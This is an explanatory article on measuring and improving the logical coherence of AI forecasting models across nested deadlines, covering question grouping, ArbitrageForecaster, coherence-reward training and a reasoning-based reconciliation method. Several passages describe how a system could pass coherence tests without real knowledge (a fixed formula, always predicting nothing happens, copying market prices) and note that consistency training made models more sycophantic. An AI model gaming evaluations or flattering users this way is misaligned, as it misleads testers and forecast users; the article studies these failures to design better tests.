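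### A prompt that asks for several horizons

FutureSearch's forecasting prompts, which Bosse and colleagues published, tell the model to think about scope before it answers. If the question is whether a company will declare bankruptcy within three months, the model should also estimate the chance over one, two and five years. According to the prompt, a model that gives 40% for twelve months might give 10% for three months, or 25% if the risk is higher in the near term.

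A model that gives a company a 40% risk of failing within a year could answer a question about the first three months just by dividing by four, which gives 10%. (A constant risk would give 12%.) To check for this, a tester can ask about two companies that both have a 40% risk over the year. One has to repay a large bond in six weeks and may not have the money. The other has been losing customers slowly for years. Most of the first company's risk falls within three months and little of the second's does, so a model that answers 10% for both is probably dividing.

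The prompt includes an instruction to use judgement, and people who train forecasters give much the same advice. But Bosse and colleagues didn't compare forecasts made with and without the instruction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

They also tested another way of using extra questions. For 500 of their forecasts, a model first wrote a few subquestions, and other model calls researched and answered them before the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, though the difference could still be chance. The instructions ruled out subquestions that were variations of the original question, so any gain came from looking into other matters. Some of it may have come from fresher news, since this research took place two days later.

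### Answering related questions together

The bot pgodzinai led Metaculus's contest of 44 bots in the last quarter of 2024. Its average score against the other bots was 13.2, where zero means average, and none of its nearest rivals scored above 8.8. Its creator, the software engineer Phil Godzin, suspects that much of its success came from its first step, in which a language model sorted related questions into groups. The bot then forecast the questions in each group together.

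The contest rewarded this because Metaculus had split many multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no questions. Other questions formed nested sets, such as whether President Biden would sign more than two, three or four executive orders. In the previous quarter, the probabilities that bots gave the options of a single multiple-choice question often added up to more than 150%.

When a bot's probabilities should add up to 100% but don't, correcting them improves its score without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a bot gives each of five options a 30% chance, for a total of 150%. Exactly one option will be right, so the average Brier score is 0.17. Scaling every answer down to 20% improves it to 0.16, though the forecast still favors no option over the others.

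Nobody can tell how much the grouping contributed, because Godzin's bot, pgodzinai, also used two news services and averaged forecasts from two language models. He expected to lose some of his advantage in the next quarter, when Metaculus would ask numeric and multiple-choice questions directly, which would make every bot's answers fit together. Even with grouping, the bot was far behind the ten professional forecasters. Both were well calibrated, but the professionals' discrimination was 44 percentage points and the bot's was 26.

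Grouping the questions in a single prompt also makes a nested-question test easy to pass, as Andrews and Sarkar found. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model shown all the candidate answers at once can make its probabilities coherent by simple arithmetic.

### A forecaster that writes its own related questions

A system that can write the related questions itself can still make its answers consistent when each question is asked in a separate session. Paleka and colleagues built one called ArbitrageForecaster. When someone asks it a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and gets a forecast for both from an ordinary model. It then treats the two forecasts as prices, works out where a bettor would move them to guarantee the largest profit, and returns the new price for the original question. If the model gives an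 event 50% and its negation 60%, the system answers 45%.

The system can still contradict itself. Suppose the underlying model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system answers the original question by comparing 50% with 60%, which gives about 55%. It answers the first paraphrase by comparing 60% with 70%, which gives about 65%. These two answers are still about 10 points apart, as the underlying model's were.

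The researchers repeated the correction on its own output up to four times with GPT-4o-mini. Four rounds require sixteen forecasts for one answer if each correction compares two questions. The system became more coherent on the checks it used for its corrections, especially the negation check, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. Cost limited the experiments to three of the ten checks, which didn't include the check on nested events.

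The lack of any gain in accuracy makes sense if the model makes the same mistake under every wording. If it gives an event 50% under one wording and 60% under another when the right answer is 10%, the average of 55% is still far too high.

### Training on a coherence reward

Andrews suggests training the model to be coherent. A developer generates groups of events with known logical relations, asks the model for their probabilities, and calculates the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. The developer then penalizes the model in proportion to that profit. The developer doesn't need to know how the events turn out, so the supply of training questions is almost unlimited. Andrews and Sarkar add that the exact calculation may give a less noisy training signal than a reward model, a second network trained to judge answers.

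A model trained on this reward alone could earn it in full by giving 0% to every event and 100% to every negation, since those answers are perfectly coherent. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved yes, so this model's Brier score on them would be about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent but warn about solutions of this kind, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, for example by maximising

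*L* + λ*C*,

where *L* measures how well the model does on ordinary tasks, *C* measures how consistent its answers are, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. Rewarding a model for matching answers doesn't ensure that it settles on the right one.

Training for accuracy can improve coherence as a side effect. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. They found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although they had not trained the model for consistency.

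Improving calibration alone may not help a model pass a nested-question test. Matta and colleagues found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of logical structure unchanged. Some methods can't correct two answers that are out of order, because they adjust every probability with the same increasing function, which preserves the order.

### Reconciling the reasons behind the forecasts

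Yuan and colleagues report large gains in both coherence and accuracy from a method that also uses the forecaster's reasoning. It has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one: its negation, a nested set, and where possible a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The groups contain about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, explaining its reasons.
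3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and reasons in the group, and gives a new probability for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model with three penalties of roughly equal weight. The first was the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The second penalized breaking the logical relations, and the third penalized moving far from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discourages needless changes. They then tested the method on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, released between May and July 2026, after Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out.

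The full method improved the Brier score of GPT-5.1's own forecasts from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares the full method with simpler methods and with versions that lack one component. Negative numbers are improvements, and the last column refers to the average size of reversals within nested sets.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in order violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
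| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that makes the answers coherent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers coherent, without seeing the reasons | +4.0% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasons | −2.7% | −79% |
| Full method without the coherence penalty | −9.7% | −37% |
| Full method with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
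| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −2% |

Improving a model's coherence doesn't necessarily improve its accuracy, or vice versa. When GPT-5.1 had to make the answers fit together without seeing the reasons, it removed every violation of the coherence rules but forecast less accurately than before. When it read the reasons but wasn't told to enforce the rules, it forecast more accurately but was almost as incoherent as before.

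The reasons account for most of the gain in accuracy. Without them, the trained model still removed 79% of the order violations, but its Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The coherence penalty made the answers more coherent but made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reasons, the related questions and the coherence penalty are all needed to improve both coherence and accuracy. That fits the table, but the related questions add little to accuracy by themselves, since a model that read ten attempts at the same question did almost as well. The gain in accuracy seems to come mainly from giving a second model several explanations to weigh, whether or not they concern different deadlines.

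### When repair is better forecasting

There is a good argument that these methods are legitimate. A careful forecaster who noticed that they had given an event a 35% chance of happening by 2030 but a 30% chance by 2040 would see the mistake and reconsider the question. The two forecasts may also rest on different evidence. In their election example, Yuan and colleagues imagine that one forecast is based on how the party chooses its nominee and the other on the economy and the polls. Someone who reads the reasoning behind both can make a better forecast than either. FutureSearch's repairs, which also compared related forecasts, made all nine of its agents slightly more accurate.

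People who use forecasts also benefit from coherence itself. A company can't plan around a 30% chance of a new tariff by June and a 20% chance by December.

A repaired set of answers may reflect better judgement or just better arithmetic. To tell which, a tester can compare the repaired forecasts with forecasts from a system that did the same amount of work on the original question alone. If related questions help the forecaster understand the subject, the repaired forecasts should be more accurate. The full method of Yuan and colleagues was more accurate than an average of ten forecasts, but the difference could be chance. It had almost no advantage over the version that read ten attempts at one question.

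Another test is which answer the repair changes more. Averaging moves 35% and 30% by the same amount, but a system that can identify why they differ should usually change the worse answer more. Over many questions with known outcomes, it should then be more accurate than averaging. The full method passes this test, with a significantly better Brier score than the smallest coherent change. The test can't show whether the improvement came from the conflict between the answers or from rereading the reasons.

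The tester can also try relations that the repair didn't use. A forecaster that has reached a better view of Iran should be able to answer a new conditional question consistently, but one that has only adjusted three numbers may not. ArbitrageForecaster did badly on this test. Yuan and colleagues measured coherence only on the three kinds of relation used in training, and only within groups of questions that the model read together. Two users who ask about different deadlines would each start a new group, so the model's answers to them could still conflict.

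### Separate sessions and undisclosed checks

Asking each question in a separate session, with no shared memory, stops a model from sorting or averaging the tester's questions. A model can still use a formula, which gives consistent answers without memory, and a system can still write its own related questions. A tester who uses the model through the developer's service also has to trust the developer that nothing carries over between sessions.

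Keeping the kinds of check secret makes it harder to design a system just to pass them. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random for each question, or having a second model write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Andrews similarly proposes an opponent that would use the results of earlier rounds to choose new problems. Both proposals are for training, but the idea also works for testing.

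Secret checks would probably catch a model trained on two or three familiar rules. They wouldn't catch the formula or the model that always predicts that nothing will happen, because those answers also satisfy rules nobody has thought of yet. The checks also stop being secret once a developer can read the questions in the service's records. If the tester keeps changing the checks, this year's score can't be compared with last year's. Keeping part of the test fixed and replacing the rest is a reasonable compromise.

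### A scheduled election against the formula

The question "Will a Democrat win a US presidential election held after today?" shows how far off a formula can be when the probability jumps on a scheduled date. The table gives answers as of December 15, 2026, from someone who treats each election as a coin toss and from a model that applies a constant risk, set so that both give 50% just after the November 2028 election.

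| Deadline | Coin toss at each election | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | 0% | 30% |
| October 1, 2028 | 0% | 46% |
| January 1, 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| January 1, 2032 | 50% | 82% |
| January 1, 2033 | 75% | 87% |

Both sets of answers are coherent. The formula looks better on a simple measure of movement, since its probability rises at every step. But it gives a 46% chance that a Democrat will win before October 2028, although there is no presidential election before then. It also adds 32 percentage points between 2029 and 2032, when there is no election either. The tester can mark these answers as wrong without waiting for any result.

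However, the coin-toss forecaster also passes, though it has no information about American politics except the calendar. A tester can check for more than that by asking the same question about a Libertarian candidate. The jump comes on the same date but should be close to zero.

A developer could also add a special rule for presidential elections, or the model could have learned one from its training text. Less famous dates, such as the day a patent expires or a court rules, are harder to prepare for, but the tester also has to do more work to make sure the event can't happen early.

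### News that should move only some answers

The tester can also add news that matters more for some deadlines than for others. Suppose a model gives a space agency's first crewed flight a 27% chance within three years and 65% within ten. The tester repeats both questions in new sessions, adding a report that the agency has postponed the flight by at least three years.

The three-year answer should fall almost to zero, but the ten-year answer should fall much less, to about 52% if the risk is still 10% a year once the delay is over. A model that uses a single annual risk can't produce both numbers. If the risk is low enough to give 1% at three years, the ten-year answer is only 3%. Raising it until the ten-year answer reaches 52% makes the three-year answer 20%.

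The test needs an equally long report about something irrelevant as a control. Invented news works best with web search turned off, since a model that searches may find that the report is false. Real news avoids this problem, but the tester has to use it before the model's earlier answers go out of date.

The right change to the three-year answer is also clearer than the right change to the ten-year answer. A long delay may be a sign that the agency is in trouble and might cancel the flight, so a ten-year answer of 35% could be as reasonable as 52%. A model fails most clearly if its three-year answer hardly moves, or if its ten-year answer falls almost to zero when the report gives no reason for such a drop.

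### Scoring the questions that resolve

Accuracy is the most direct evidence that a model knows something about a subject, so a test should include some short deadlines. A nested set might have deadlines of one month, three months, one year and ten years. After three months, the tester can score the first two answers against what happened.

The number of questions needed to show that a model knows more than the base rate depends on how much more it knows. In Bosse and colleagues' question set, 29% of questions resolved yes, and someone who answered 29% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. If the difference in squared error varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 90 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting this gap. For a weaker model that scored 0.187, the same chance would require more than 1,200 questions.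 The one-month and three-month answers about the same subject usually share an outcome, so together they count for little more than one question.

The outcomes at the near deadlines have to be uncertain too. If every event is very unlikely within three months, a model that always says 0% will score almost perfectly on the three-month questions. A model with web access could also copy market prices for the near deadlines, where markets are most common, and still fill in the ten-year answer with a formula.
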